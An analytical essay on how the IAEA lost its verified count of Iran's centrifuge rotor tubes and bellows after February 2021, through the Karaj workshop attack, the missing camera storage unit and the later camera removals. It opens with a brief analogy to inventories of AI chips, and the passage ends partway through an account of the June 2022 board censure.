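# How the IAEA Lost Track of Iran's Centrifuge Production, 2021–2022, and What It Means for Counting AI Hardware

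## How inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges before 2021

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes to check that states do not use them to make weapons. From 16 January 2016, its inspectors kept a running count of the parts Iran uses to build gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They did this under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal that Iran concluded in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2021 Iran stopped supplying the figures. That June, saboteurs struck a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and the recording from one of the IAEA's cameras there went missing. In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove its 27 cameras. The IAEA now says it cannot restore the count.

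Anyone keeping an international inventory of AI chips, the processors specialised for training and running artificial intelligence models, would face a similar problem. Chips, like centrifuge parts, are manufactured goods, so inspectors would have to know how many the factories have made as well as how many they can see.

### Centrifuges, rotor tubes and bellows

Natural uranium is almost entirely the isotope U-238. Less than one per cent of it is U-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use, and enrichment raises that share. Power reactors commonly run on uranium with a few per cent of U-235, while weapon-grade uranium usually has 90 per cent or more. According to the US Congressional Research Service, gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain U-238, drift towards the wall of the spinning cylinder, leaving the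 gas nearer the axis slightly richer in U-235. Because one machine enriches the gas very little, operators pipe machines together into cascades and pass the gas from one to the next. Many Iranian cascades have about 160 to 170 machines.

Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU) per year. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021), a technical survey of Iran's models, puts the IR-1, Iran's oldest and most common centrifuge, at about 0.8 SWU a year. It cites estimates of 3 to 4 SWU each for the later IR-2m and IR-4. Iran claims 6 for each of those models and 10 for the newer IR-6.

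A centrifuge's rotor, a thin-walled cylinder that spins in a vacuum inside a casing, does the separating. A longer and faster rotor separates better but is more likely to break apart. As a long rotor speeds up, it passes through critical velocities at which it can flex and vibrate violently. Iranian engineers deal with this by building the rotor from several shorter tubes joined by bellows, flexible rings that let the assembly bend a little without breaking. They also built single-tube models that stay below the critical velocities but have a lower output.

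In the IR-1, the tubes are aluminium, 40 cm long and 10.5 cm across, and the bellows are maraging steel, an especially strong alloy. The rotor assembly is about 180 cm long, long enough for four such tubes. The IR-2m has two carbon-fibre tubes with a steel bellows between them. In the IR-4, the bellows is also carbon fibre, and Voûte and Lincy think the IR-6 is probably built the same way.

Inspectors can use these numbers to calculate how many machines a stock of parts could make. An IR-2m needs two tubes and one bellows, so T tubes and B bellows yield at most T/2 or B machines, whichever is smaller. A casing cannot enrich uranium without a rotor. The negotiators of the JCPOA relied on this when they allowed Iran to start making up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year at the end of the deal's eighth year, provided it made them without rotors until the end of year ten.

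Rotor tubes and bellows are also hard to make. Flow-forming machines press a metal blank into a thin, seamless tube, and filament-winding machines make carbon-fibre tubes by winding the fibre around a core called a mandrel. Only high-quality fibre makes a tube strong and stiff enough for the faster centrifuges, and every rotating part must balance almost perfectly. A 2011 United Nations report listed centrifuge items, including construction materials and technologies, that Iran could not then produce itself. By 2021, Voûte and Lincy judged that these items probably no longer held Iran back. That weakened the case for relying on export controls and made counting inside Iran more important.

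The count mattered mainly because it helped inspectors rule out secret enrichment plants. Inspectors who regularly visited declared plants would have a good chance of noticing if Iran enriched uranium to weapon grade there. Voûte and Lincy call the production of weapon fuel at hidden sites a "sneakout". Iran could equip a hidden plant with centrifuges in two ways. It could divert machines or parts from its declared stock, which would then come up short, or it could build machines from parts that inspectors had never recorded. Inspectors who can rule out both have good grounds for saying that no such plant exists, even though they cannot search the whole country. A hidden plant also needs uranium, which the JCPOA provided for monitoring separately, from the ore stage onwards.

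A hidden enrichment plant could be smaller if it used more advanced centrifuges. The deal left Iran 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at its main enrichment plant, which at 0.8 SWU each come to about 4,050 SWU a year. Matching that would take 1,000 to 1,350 IR-2m machines, on the lower estimates of their output, or about 405 IR-6 machines (two or three cascades) if Iran's claim for them is right. That claim may well be too high, since outside estimates for the IR-2m fall well short of the official figure. But even at half the claimed output, some 800 IR-6 machines would be enough, so an error of a few hundred rotors in the count matters much more for the advanced models than for the IR-1.

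### Two sources of authority

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA is a binding treaty that covers nuclear material. Under it, inspectors check that declared uranium is where Iran says it is, and once a year they verify the physical inventory at each declared facility. A rotor tube contains no uranium until someone installs it and feeds in gas, so the agreement does not provide for counting tubes or placing cameras in the workshops that make them.

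Two further instruments helped the IAEA monitor Iran's nuclear program, but neither provides for a count of centrifuge parts. The Additional Protocol, which Iran applied provisionally during the deal, requires a state to give the IAEA more information and open more places to its inspectors. Modified Code 3.1, a rule in the arrangements that accompany the safeguards agreement, sets how early a state must tell the IAEA about a new facility.

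That count rested on the JCPOA alone. The public argument over the deal was mostly about uranium. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, sums up the main limits as enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg for 15 years. The transparency measures for centrifuge parts were to last 20 years. The United Nations Security Council asked the IAEA in July 2015 to verify Iran's commitments, and the IAEA's board authorised the work that August, subject to the availability of funds. The cost was modest, at €9.2 million a year for the JCPOA work and the Additional Protocol together, according to the IAEA's quarterly report of September 2021, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Of that, €4.0 million had to come from extra contributions by member states in 2021.

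In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop "voluntary transparency measures", among which it listed both modified Code 3.1 and the measures on centrifuge component manufacturing. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, replied that Code 3.1 was a legal obligation that Iran could not suspend on its own, but he had no comparable treaty provision to cite for the component workshops.

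### The rules in Annex I

*Annex I* of the deal contains the technical commitments, which cover a centrifuge from the raw tube to the broken machine. Paragraph numbers below follow the copy that the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, hosts online.

Paragraph 80.1 required Iran to give the IAEA an initial inventory of all existing rotor tubes and bellows and to report every later change. Inspectors could verify the inventory by counting and numbering the items, including those already inside finished centrifuges. Numbering lets an inspector recognise a particular tube on a later visit, so a state cannot have the same tube counted in two places.

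Under paragraph 80.2, Iran declared all the places and equipment it used to make these parts, namely the flow-forming machines, filament-winding machines and mandrels. The IAEA could monitor that equipment continuously through containment and surveillance, its term for seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved an item or used a machine between inspections. Annex I also let the IAEA use electronic seals that transmit their status to inspectors at the site.

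Iran had to make rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA had under continuous containment and surveillance. Annex I has no rule on carbon fibre. The Joint Commission, where the parties to the deal settled questions of implementation, set this requirement in a decision of 14 January 2016, two days before the deal took effect. The decision became public only at the end of that year, among the papers circulated with the IAEA's *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016).

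Paragraphs 29 and 70 required Iran to take its surplus centrifuges out of service and store them in Hall B of the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran could withdraw a stored IR-1 only as a one-for-one replacement for a failed or damaged one, and paragraph 30 required the IAEA to confirm that the old machine had failed before Iran removed it. In its Implementation Day report (2016), the IAEA recorded that Iran had moved all the machines from its pilot plant's IR-2m and IR-4 cascades, 164 in each, to Hall B.

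Paragraph 62 kept new production of the IR-1 near zero. Iran had to use its spare IR-1 machines until the stock fell to 500, and could then make new ones only at the average monthly failure rate. Under paragraphs 32 and 40, Iran could mechanically test no more than two single machines of each listed type at a time, and only at the pilot plant and the Tehran Research Centre. Without such limits, rotors could easily go missing during testing, since testing new designs destroys some of them and wrecked rotors are hard to count.

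Annex I set out a procedure for access to places that Iran had not declared. If the IAEA and Iran could not settle the agency's concerns about a location within 14 days of its request for access, the members of the Joint Commission had up to 7 days to advise on a solution and Iran had 3 more to carry it out, 24 days in total. The IAEA first needed a reason to ask about a particular place, and a gap in the parts count could have shown that centrifuges were missing but not where to look.

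### The count as a ledger

Taken together, the rules work like a stock account:

present stock = opening stock + production − losses

The IAEA could apply it separately to tubes, to bellows and to finished machines of each model. Each term had its own check.

| Term | How inspectors checked it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Iran's initial inventory, which inspectors verified by counting and numbering tubes and bellows | 80.1 |
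| Production | Iran's reports of changes; cameras and seals on the declared manufacturing equipment; surveillance of carbon fibre; the limit on new IR-1 machines | 62, 80.1, 80.2, Joint Commission decision |
| Losses | Confirmation of each failure before removal; replacement one for one; testing at two sites only | 29.1, 30, 32, 40 |
| Present stock | Repeated item counts; cameras and seals on stored machines; access to the enrichment halls | 70, 71, 80.1 |

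In a hypothetical case, Iran starts with 8,000 tubes, makes 500 and breaks 300, so the ledger should show 8,200. If inspectors count 8,200, no recorded tube is missing. If they count only 8,000, then 200 are missing, enough for 100 IR-2m machines, and the IAEA can ask Iran where those 200 tubes went.

Now suppose that the workshop also made 400 tubes unobserved, and that Iran sent them elsewhere without reporting them. The inspectors still count 8,200 and the account still balances. Counting confirms that the listed items exist, but it cannot reveal unlisted ones, which could supply a hidden plant. Only a production record that does not depend on Iran's reports can catch the extra 400 tubes, and the IAEA's cameras on the flow-forming and winding machines provided one.

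False reports of losses would have the same effect. If Iran reported 100 undamaged rotors as wrecked and took them away, the recorded stock would fall by 100 and still match the number on the shelves. This is why inspectors need to see a failed machine before it is written off.

The opening stock was the least certain of the four terms, because no camera had recorded how Iran had built it up. According to IAEA findings that Voûte and Lincy cite, Iran imported about 2,000 components and sub-assemblies between 1985 and 2002. It also made its own for more than a decade before the deal. Inspectors could count the tubes that Iran presented in 2016, but to detect any it might have held back, the IAEA had to rely on the Additional Protocol, the access procedure and information from member states. As long as the production record stayed complete, though, a hidden stock from before 2016 could not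 grow.

Inspectors call the unbroken record of inspections, seals and camera data "continuity of knowledge". It lets them trust an earlier count and check only what has changed since. The baseline is the verified starting inventory. Once inspectors confirm the balance on a later day, that balance can become the baseline for the next period. If the record breaks, the last confirmed balance remains the baseline and everything after it is open to doubt. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), any later Iranian declaration of centrifuges would therefore have to be consistent with the situation before 21 February 2021.

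### Breaches under observation, 2019 to early 2021

The United States announced its withdrawal from the deal on 8 May 2018. Exactly one year later, Iran declared that it would stop carrying out some of its commitments, and it then did so in stages.

Most of these steps broke the deal's limits in view of inspectors. In November 2019 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that had campaigned against the deal, listed breaches from the IAEA's latest report. FDD (2019) noted that Iran had run mechanical tests on three IR-4 machines at once for twelve days, where Annex I allowed two, and had prepared a test location not provided for in the deal. Iran had also used its declared manufacturing equipment for purposes outside the deal, such as making centrifuges of a type or number that the JCPOA did not allow. In January 2021 it began mechanical testing at a workshop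 at Natanz, again outside the two agreed sites.

FDD correctly counted these as violations, but they did less harm to the production count than the list suggests, because a tube made beyond a limit is still counted if Iran makes it in front of a camera. When Iran announced in January 2020 that its programme was free of all operational restrictions, it also promised to keep cooperating with the IAEA as before, and the cameras stayed in place.

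The IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report* (2019) records that on 24 September 2019 inspectors verified that Iran had begun to make rotor tubes with some carbon fibre that had not been under continuous containment and surveillance. The same report adds that the IAEA still monitored the manufacture of tubes and bellows continuously, so inspectors could still count finished tubes. But the IAEA lost a second line of evidence, because inspectors who track the fibre can compare the quantity that enters a workshop with the tubes that come out. Untracked fibre could also feed an undeclared winding machine, which the cameras would not cover. Nothing in the IAEA's reports indicates that such a machine existed. By September 2021, however, the IAEA could no longer tell to what extent Iran was still using unmonitored fibre.

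### February 2021 and the sealed recordings

On 29 January 2021 Iran told the IAEA that under a new law it would end all inspections beyond those in the safeguards agreement. Grossi replied on 11 February that the IAEA might then be unable to recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work later. On 15 February Iran said it would stop these additional inspections on 23 February.

Two days before the deadline, Grossi negotiated a stopgap with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. In the IAEA's joint statement with Iran (2021), Iran agreed to keep applying its safeguards agreement fully and without limitation. Under a technical understanding lasting up to three months, the IAEA's cameras and other instruments would keep running and storing data, but the IAEA would not see it for the time being. The storage media stayed in Iran under IAEA seal.

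On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped declaring its production and inventory of tubes, bellows and rotor assemblies, letting inspectors verify them, and applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA lost access to the recordings from the workshops, the test sites and the store in Hall B. Its inspectors kept regular access to the enrichment plants, though not daily access on request, and could still count the machines in the halls. On 25 August, for example, they verified 30 cascades of IR-1, six of IR-2m and two of IR-4 centrifuges at the Fuel Enrichment Plant. They could not say how many more machines or loose rotors Iran had elsewhere.

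On 11 April 2021 an explosion at that plant destroyed a large number of centrifuges. By late August Iran had 29 IR-1 cascades enriching uranium again, up from 15 at the end of the previous reporting period. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021), from a Washington institute that has long tracked Iran's programme, concluded that Iran must have had enough machines in stock to replace at least half of those installed on the day of the explosion. Normally the IAEA could have used the cameras in the store to count the IR-1 machines Iran took out, and worked out the losses from that count. Without access to the recordings, it could not determine either number.

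The recordings were meant to let the IAEA fill such gaps later. If it received a complete set, it could work through the missing months and enter production and losses in the ledger. Until then Iran held the recordings, and although an IAEA seal would show whether someone had opened a container, it could not stop Iran from destroying the contents. When the first three months ran out on 24 May 2021, Grossi and Salehi agreed that the equipment would keep recording and the data would stay in storage until 24 June. Four days later Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the understanding, but that it would refrain from erasing the data for up to a month. It did not answer the IAEA's question about what would happen after 24 June. The IAEA had only informal indications from Iranian authorities that the cameras were still working and the data was still in storage.

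Even an undisturbed camera needs regular servicing. The IAEA's standard practice is to service equipment at least every three months if it does not regularly transmit its data to Vienna. Technicians have to replace the memory cards and batteries within that time, Albright and colleagues explain, or the equipment may stop collecting data. Inspectors can detect a fault in a transmitting camera when the signal stops, but if a camera only stores data, they may not discover a failure until they next open the housing, when the missing data can no longer be recovered.

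Inspectors had last checked the cameras and exchanged the storage media in late May, so the three months ended around 24 August 2021. The IAEA asked for access to all the locations between 21 and 29 August, and Iran did not grant it in time. Iran had already taken down the four cameras in the Karaj workshop after the attack there on 23 June.

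## The Karaj attack and the missing camera recording, June to December 2021

The IAEA had four cameras in the workshop at the TESA complex in Karaj where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows. The attack took place on 23 June 2021, one day before the last agreed extension of recording and storage expired. Iran at first suggested that it had foiled a sabotage plot, Bloomberg (2021) reported, but satellite images later posted by an Israeli group called The Intel Lab showed pieces of the roof missing. Iran blamed Israel. It removed all four cameras, and its own account was the only information the IAEA had about what had happened to them.

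### The unanswered letters

On 9 July the IAEA wrote to Iran asking to check the state of the cameras. Iran did not reply. On 12 August the IAEA repeated the request and added that new cameras had to be installed and running before Iran resumed making tubes and bellows at the site. This became its main demand for the rest of the year, because cameras installed later would miss any parts already made.

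Over the same summer, the IAEA received informal assurances that its cameras in Iran were still working. These could not have been true of Karaj, and the IAEA had no way to check the other sites.

Iran replied on 30 August that the cameras were "available for visual observation" at the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the government body that runs the nuclear programme. On 3 September the IAEA asked to visit the next day to assess the cameras, remove their storage media and leave the media in Iran under IAEA seal.

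### The viewing on 4 September

Inspectors saw the cameras 73 days after the attack. They found the remnants of one camera, a second that was severely damaged and two that appeared intact. The IAEA told its board on 7 September that inspectors had removed the storage media from the other three cameras and sealed the media without examining them. The February arrangement still barred the IAEA from viewing the recordings, so it could not even check whether the media were readable.

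The remnants of the destroyed camera did not include its storage medium or its recording unit. On 6 September the IAEA asked Iran to find both and to explain why they were absent. In its November report, the IAEA specified that the remnants contained no fragments of either part.

By the time the inspectors arrived in September, Iran had collected the cameras and moved them to another site. The IAEA had not examined the workshop after the attack, so it could not say where the pieces had fallen or who had handled them since. Inspectors at the scene in June might have been able to tell whether the attack had destroyed the recording unit or someone had removed it, but by September they had only an incomplete set of parts to examine.

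### The September agreement

The IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency, was due to meet on 13 September. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were pushing for a resolution to censure Iran. *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* (Davenport, 2021) reports that a European official thought it was almost certain to pass. A censure would have had little immediate effect, but it could have led the board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, as the board had done in 2006. Iran's new president, Ebrahim Raisi, had warned on 8 September that an "unconstructive" step by the board would disrupt the talks on restoring the deal.

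On 12 September Grossi met Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor at the AEOI, in Tehran, and Iran avoided the censure. The only paragraph on equipment in their joint statement, which the IAEA published the same day, allows inspectors to "service the identified equipment and replace their storage media". The media stay in Iran under the seals of both the IAEA and the AEOI. The published text does not list the identified equipment. In his covering note to the board, Grossi paraphrased the sentence and left out the word "identified".

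From 20 to 22 September, almost four weeks past the three-month limit, inspectors serviced the equipment and exchanged the media everywhere they needed to except Karaj. The IAEA could not yet tell whether any camera had stopped during those weeks, since the media went straight back under seal.

The IAEA had written on 16 September asking Iran to help it replace the four Karaj cameras during the same visit. It sent three more letters between 22 and 24 September. In the last, it said its inspectors would come to the workshop on 25 or 26 September to install the cameras or, if repairs were still under way, to confirm that production had not resumed. According to the IAEA, Iran had not formally answered any of these three letters when the inspectors arrived on 26 September. Iran refused to let them into the workshop.

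Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, defended the refusal on Twitter that day, as the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2021) reported. Iran had said during the talks in Tehran and Vienna that Karaj was still under security and judicial investigation, he wrote, and this was why the statement referred to "identified equipment". According to the IAEA, Iran first raised the exclusion on 27 September, at a board meeting and in a letter. Grossi maintained that his discussions with Eslami had covered every location.

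These accounts conflict on what the two men said to each other, and the published statement does not settle the matter, though its wording favours Iran. It allowed inspectors to service cameras and change their storage media, but by September the workshop had no cameras. Installing four new ones is a different job, and Iran argued in October that the agreement did not cover it. The letters weaken Iran's case. Four days after the meeting the IAEA treated Karaj as part of the agreed visit, and Iran had ten days to correct it in writing before the inspectors arrived. It is also hard to see why Grossi would have agreed to leave out the one workshop where he had been demanding new cameras for a month, although he may have thought a vague sentence better than no access anywhere.

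The IAEA board had by then ended its September meeting without censuring Iran. The three European governments said on 27 September that they were "profoundly concerned" and were considering a response. In October the IAEA asked for access to the workshop twice more, and Iran refused both times.

### Production without cameras

On 16 November *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Iran had resumed work at Karaj in August and had since made parts for about 170 advanced centrifuges. The IAEA reported a day later that it could not verify whether production had resumed. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) notes that the newspaper found no evidence that Iran was diverting centrifuges from the site to secret work.

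If the officials were right, the machines were already running when Iran turned the inspectors away on 26 September. Iran said the site was under investigation, which would explain why it kept inspectors out but not why its own engineers could work there.

Nobody outside Iran could check the newspaper's figure directly, but the IAEA's inspectors could still count machines in the enrichment halls. On 29 August they found ten IR-6 centrifuges in one of the two cascades that Iran was preparing for that model at Fordow, its underground enrichment plant. On 9 November the same cascade held 166. Iran had installed 156 more in about ten weeks, close to the number it had reportedly made parts for.

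When a reporter asked Grossi on 17 December whether the new centrifuges had come from Karaj, he replied, "It would be a logical conclusion" (Masterson, 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*). Karaj is the most likely source, but Iran could also have built some of the machines from parts it already had. The IAEA had no current count of rotors, so it could not tell whether Iran had done so.

### Two accounts of the cameras

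Iran responded in a note that the IAEA circulated to its member states as *Communication Dated 28 October 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran stated that the measures agreed in September were not legal obligations and that its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the IAEA's cameras to launch the attack. It asked the IAEA to waive the cameras' immunity, the legal protection that stops a state from searching or seizing the agency's property, so that Iranian investigators could examine them.

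Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea that the cameras had helped anyone. He explained that the IAEA uses commercially available cameras, verifies them on delivery and keeps them under continuity of knowledge from then on. He did not waive the immunity, but agreed that Iranian officials could inspect the cameras with IAEA inspectors present if Iran asked. In December he called the allegation "absurd" and insisted that nobody could tamper with the cameras.

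His argument is strong for the period before a camera reaches the workshop. It is weaker for the months after February 2021, when the IAEA had no regular access to Karaj, though anyone who tampered with a camera there would first have had to get past Iran's own security. A remote attacker would also have gained little from equipment that stored its pictures on site. In October, Iran was still investigating its suspicion and had not published a finding.

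The two sides also disagreed about the missing storage unit. On 17 December Grossi showed reporters in Vienna a camera of the type used at Karaj. He doubted that the unit could simply have vanished, called its disappearance "very strange" and said he hoped Iran would find an answer. The AEOI replied within a day that the attack had destroyed the records. The same explanation appeared in Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021).

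Iran's explanation is possible. The damage in the workshop was uneven, with one camera wrecked while two seemed untouched, and whatever broke up that camera could have destroyed its memory too. But Iran kept other remains of the same camera and showed them to the inspectors, and these included no fragment of either missing part. Workers clearing up the damage may have thrown the pieces away. Iranian investigators may also have kept the recording unit as evidence because they suspected the cameras. That is conjecture and would contradict the AEOI's statement, but it would explain the missing parts without any plan to hide centrifuge production.

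Grossi's doubts were reasonable, but they did not show that Iran had the storage medium. The IAEA could establish only that Iran had neither handed it over nor accounted for it in a way inspectors could check.

### The December agreement

Grossi returned to Tehran on 23 November and left without an agreement. The next day he warned that he was close to being unable to guarantee continuity of knowledge (RFE/RL, 2021). The Biden administration said it would call a special board meeting if Iran did not give access to Karaj by the end of the year. Negotiations on restoring the deal were due to resume in Vienna on 29 November.

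On 15 December Grossi and Eslami reached an agreement. The IAEA would show Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera on 19 December, with its inspectors present, and would install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. The two sides would also keep working on other safeguards questions. None of the points in the IAEA's summary dealt with the missing storage medium.

Iran presented the concession as its own choice. *Iran voluntarily allows IAEA to replace its damaged cameras with new ones* (2021), a report by the Iranian news agency ISNA, said that investigators had finished checking the damaged cameras and that the IAEA had taken steps to condemn the attack. Iran had also avoided the special board meeting, as it had avoided the censure in September.

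By the end of December the IAEA had put cameras back in the workshop and exchanged the storage media in all its other JCPOA cameras in Iran. When Grossi announced the agreement, he said it would let the agency "resume necessary continuity of knowledge" at Karaj. Two days later he said the cameras would help to "put the story back together".

The new cameras could do only part of this, because they could not record any tubes that Iran had already made in the autumn. To work out how many there were, the IAEA would have needed Iran's own production records and some independent way to check them.

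### How long the gap lasted

The length of the gap depends on when the IAEA last changed the storage media at Karaj and when its new cameras started.

The best evidence suggests that inspectors last replaced the storage media on about 24 May. Grossi's deadline of about 24 August for the next service implies that the last one was in late May. In its September report, the IAEA also said that it had been unable to confirm the operation of several types of equipment or exchange their media since 25 May. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* states that inspectors serviced the equipment and installed new storage when the two sides extended the arrangement on 24 May.

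None of this evidence mentions Karaj. The IAEA's remark about 25 May appears in its paragraphs on stored centrifuges, mechanical testing and heavy water, but not in the paragraph on rotor tubes and bellows. Davenport and Masterson both write that the IAEA had no access to Karaj after February. If technicians had no access either, nobody changed the storage media there in May, and the missing storage medium may have contained up to four months of recordings, from 23 February to 23 June.

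"Access" in their articles more likely means inspection. The IAEA's three-month rule would have required a service at Karaj in May, as it did elsewhere. In its September report, the agency complained at length about Iran's obstruction but did not mention a missed service there that spring. RFE/RL also reported that in May Gharibabadi spoke of the data from the past three months and the data for the next month as separate batches, which fits the media having been exchanged between the two periods. The missing medium therefore probably held 30 days of recordings, from 24 May to 23 June.

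The IAEA reported that it had reinstalled cameras at Karaj by the end of December, but it did not give the day. It could not have done so before the agreement of 15 December. Counting from the attack, the workshop was without working IAEA cameras for 175 to 191 days, or about six months. The gap may be a few days shorter if the undamaged cameras kept recording after the attack until Iran took them down.

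| Period in 2021 | Cameras at Karaj | Recordings at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February to about 24 May | Running | In Iran under seal; the IAEA had not viewed them |
| About 24 May to 23 June | Running | Three media under seal and unexamined, one of them from a severely damaged camera; the fourth missing |
| 23 June to late December | None | None |
| From late December | New cameras running | To be stored in Iran under seal |

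Iran could not have made parts for the whole six months. If it resumed production in August, as the officials told *The Wall Street Journal*, it made parts without cameras for three and a half to five months.

Inspectors might still be able to count production for the month before the attack one day, if the three surviving media are readable and their cameras covered the same machines as the fourth. The IAEA's reports do not describe what each camera covered, so the fourth may have been the only one to film a particular machine. Inspectors cannot recover a count for the second half of the year, because no cameras were recording.

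### Whether Iran diverted parts

The missing medium is weak evidence that Iran was hiding parts. Iran already held all the recordings and could have refused ever to hand them over, so it had little reason to remove one medium in secret. Removing it would have hidden only what that camera alone had filmed, and Iran left the media from the other three cameras for the inspectors to seal. If Iran wanted to make rotors unseen, it could do so far more easily after the attack, when there were no cameras.

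The months without cameras matter more, and the newspaper's figures allow a rough estimate of what Iran made in that time. It reported parts for 170 machines between some point in August and 16 November, or roughly 11 to 15 machines a week. At that pace Iran would have made parts for 240 to 270 machines by the end of December, about one and a half cascades. The number may be higher, since Masterson notes that production sped up in November. If they were all IR-6 machines and performed as Iran claims, 250 of them would have about 60 per cent of the enrichment capacity of the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges that the deal left at the main plant, or about 30 per cent at half the claimed output.

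Most of the parts that Iran had reportedly made by mid-November may have gone into the 156 new machines that inspectors saw at Fordow. By 23 February 2022 Iran had installed a second cascade of 166 IR-6 centrifuges there, so inspectors could see 322 more IR-6 machines than in August. That increase is larger than the estimate of unrecorded production, which makes it less likely that Iran sent a large share of its output to a hidden site.

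Iran could have filled Fordow partly with machines from its existing stock and sent newly made ones elsewhere, and the inspectors at Fordow would have seen the same 322 machines. Some of the 322 may also have come from parts that Iran made in January 2022, after the cameras returned and before it moved production out of Karaj. The IAEA could not tell these sources apart because it knew how many rotors Iran had in February 2021 but not how many it had made or broken since.

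The IAEA had repeatedly said it had no indication of a secret weapons programme in Iran, but this is little reassurance about a workshop without cameras.

In June 2022 the IAEA wrote that it was not certain Iran had made nothing at Karaj before the new cameras started recording, and that because of the lost data it could not recover full continuity of knowledge of tube and bellows production since 23 February 2021. It could still check whether Iran's future declarations were consistent with all the other information it had, including the surviving recordings. But if Iran had made 100 rotors in October 2021 and left them out of a declaration, the declaration could pass that check, because no camera was there to record them.

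## Moved workshops and the removal of 27 cameras, January to June 2022

The new cameras at Karaj ran for about a month. On 19 January 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would make rotor tubes and bellows at a new location in Esfahan, a city in central Iran with several nuclear plants, and that the agency could adjust its monitoring accordingly. On 22 January inspectors put seals on all the production machines in the Karaj workshop and then removed the cameras. Two days later they installed cameras at Esfahan.

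According to Press TV's *Iran transfers centrifuge machines from Karaj to Natanz for security reasons* (2022), AEOI spokesman Behrouz Kamalvandi said in April that Iran had left Karaj because the attack had forced it to protect its machines better.

### Sealed machines and filmed machines

An inspector attaches a seal to a machine so that nobody can run it without breaking the seal or leaving a mark on it. If the seal is intact on the next visit, the machine has made nothing in between. On 4 April Iran told the IAEA that it had moved all the sealed machines from Karaj to its site at Natanz. Inspectors checked them the same day and found the seals in place, from which the IAEA concluded that the machines "therefore, were not operating". It needed no recordings for this. (The IAEA also had electronic seals in Iran, which store data, but Iran had withheld that data since February 2021.)

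The seals stayed on the Karaj machines until 12 April, so the machines made no tubes or bellows during those 80 days. Few other production figures since February 2021 are as certain.

Inspectors cannot seal a machine that has to run, however. A camera lets the factory operate while inspectors count the tubes it makes, provided they can watch the recordings. At Esfahan the IAEA could not, because the recordings were stored in Iran, like all the others since February 2021. On 6 April, ten weeks after installing the cameras, the agency could not confirm whether the workshop had started production, and it knew less about the workshop than about the machines Iran had just moved to another site.

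Inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj before removing the cameras there, and installed cameras at Natanz before removing the seals, so the machines were either sealed or on camera throughout the move. But this method covers only machines that inspectors know about, and only from the day they attach the first seal.

### Two places to make rotors

On 9 April Iran asked the IAEA to install cameras on the machines at Natanz. The agency finished the work and unsealed the machines on 12 April, and the next day Iran said it would start using them immediately to make rotor tubes and bellows (IAEA). Kamalvandi said on 16 April that the machines were running, but the IAEA had no evidence of this beyond Iran's statements.

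The IAEA did not at first disclose where at Natanz the machines were. Later that month Grossi said that Iran had set up the workshop in a hall of the underground Fuel Enrichment Plant, according to The Business Standard's *Iran set up centrifuge-parts workshop underground at Natanz, IAEA says*. An underground hall had an obvious appeal after the attack at Karaj, which had torn away pieces of the roof, although the explosion of April 2021 had wrecked centrifuges in the same plant. Inspectors regularly visited the plant, but they had no right to count the tubes that Iran made there.

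Less is publicly known about the Esfahan workshop. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, where Albright works, noted that Iran had not revealed its exact location. The institute suggested it might be at the main Esfahan site, where satellite images had shown new construction at the entrances to tunnels under a mountain in late 2020 or early 2021.

It is also unclear which machines Iran used at Esfahan. According to a summary of Murphy (2022), *Iran Moves Centrifuge Parts Production Out Of Disputed Workshop, IAEA Says*, Iran moved equipment there from Karaj, and Kamalvandi said that some machines had gone to Esfahan and some to Natanz. But the IAEA reported that inspectors sealed all the machines at Karaj on 22 January and that Iran moved them all to Natanz. The IAEA also installed cameras at Esfahan to keep "the machines intended for the production" under monitoring,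 which suggests that the workshop there had machines too. Iran may have taken some out of Karaj before 22 January, or it may have had others elsewhere. The IAEA's reports on the move do not settle this or give the number of machines at either site.

Diplomats described the Esfahan workshop as slightly larger than the one at Karaj, according to *Iran Moves Machines for Making Centrifuge Parts to Natanz*, a Reuters story in The Algemeiner. The story also raised the question of whether Iran would use both sites to increase output. If it did, the pace reported for Karaj in autumn 2021, 11 to 15 machines a week, could understate total output by half or more, and any later gap would be larger.

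If the cameras worked, they recorded Esfahan from 24 January to 9 June, about four and a half months, and Natanz for about eight weeks from 12 April. Iran's acting ambassador to the IAEA, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, confirmed on 14 April that the agency would not see any of the recordings until all sides had restored the JCPOA (Press TV, *Iran envoy*, 2022).

### The censure of 8 June

The vote that led Iran to end this monitoring was about uranium, not centrifuges. Since 2018 the IAEA had been investigating uranium at places Iran had never declared. The activities there dated from before 2004, when Iran had an organised weapons programme, but the safeguards agreement still obliged Iran to account for the material. By May 2022 the uranium at three places remained unexplained. Iran's only recent explanation was that saboteurs had contaminated them, and it offered no evidence (Davenport 2022, *IAEA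 Board Rebukes Iran*). Eslami, the head of the AEOI, said the investigation was based on fake documents from Iran's enemies.

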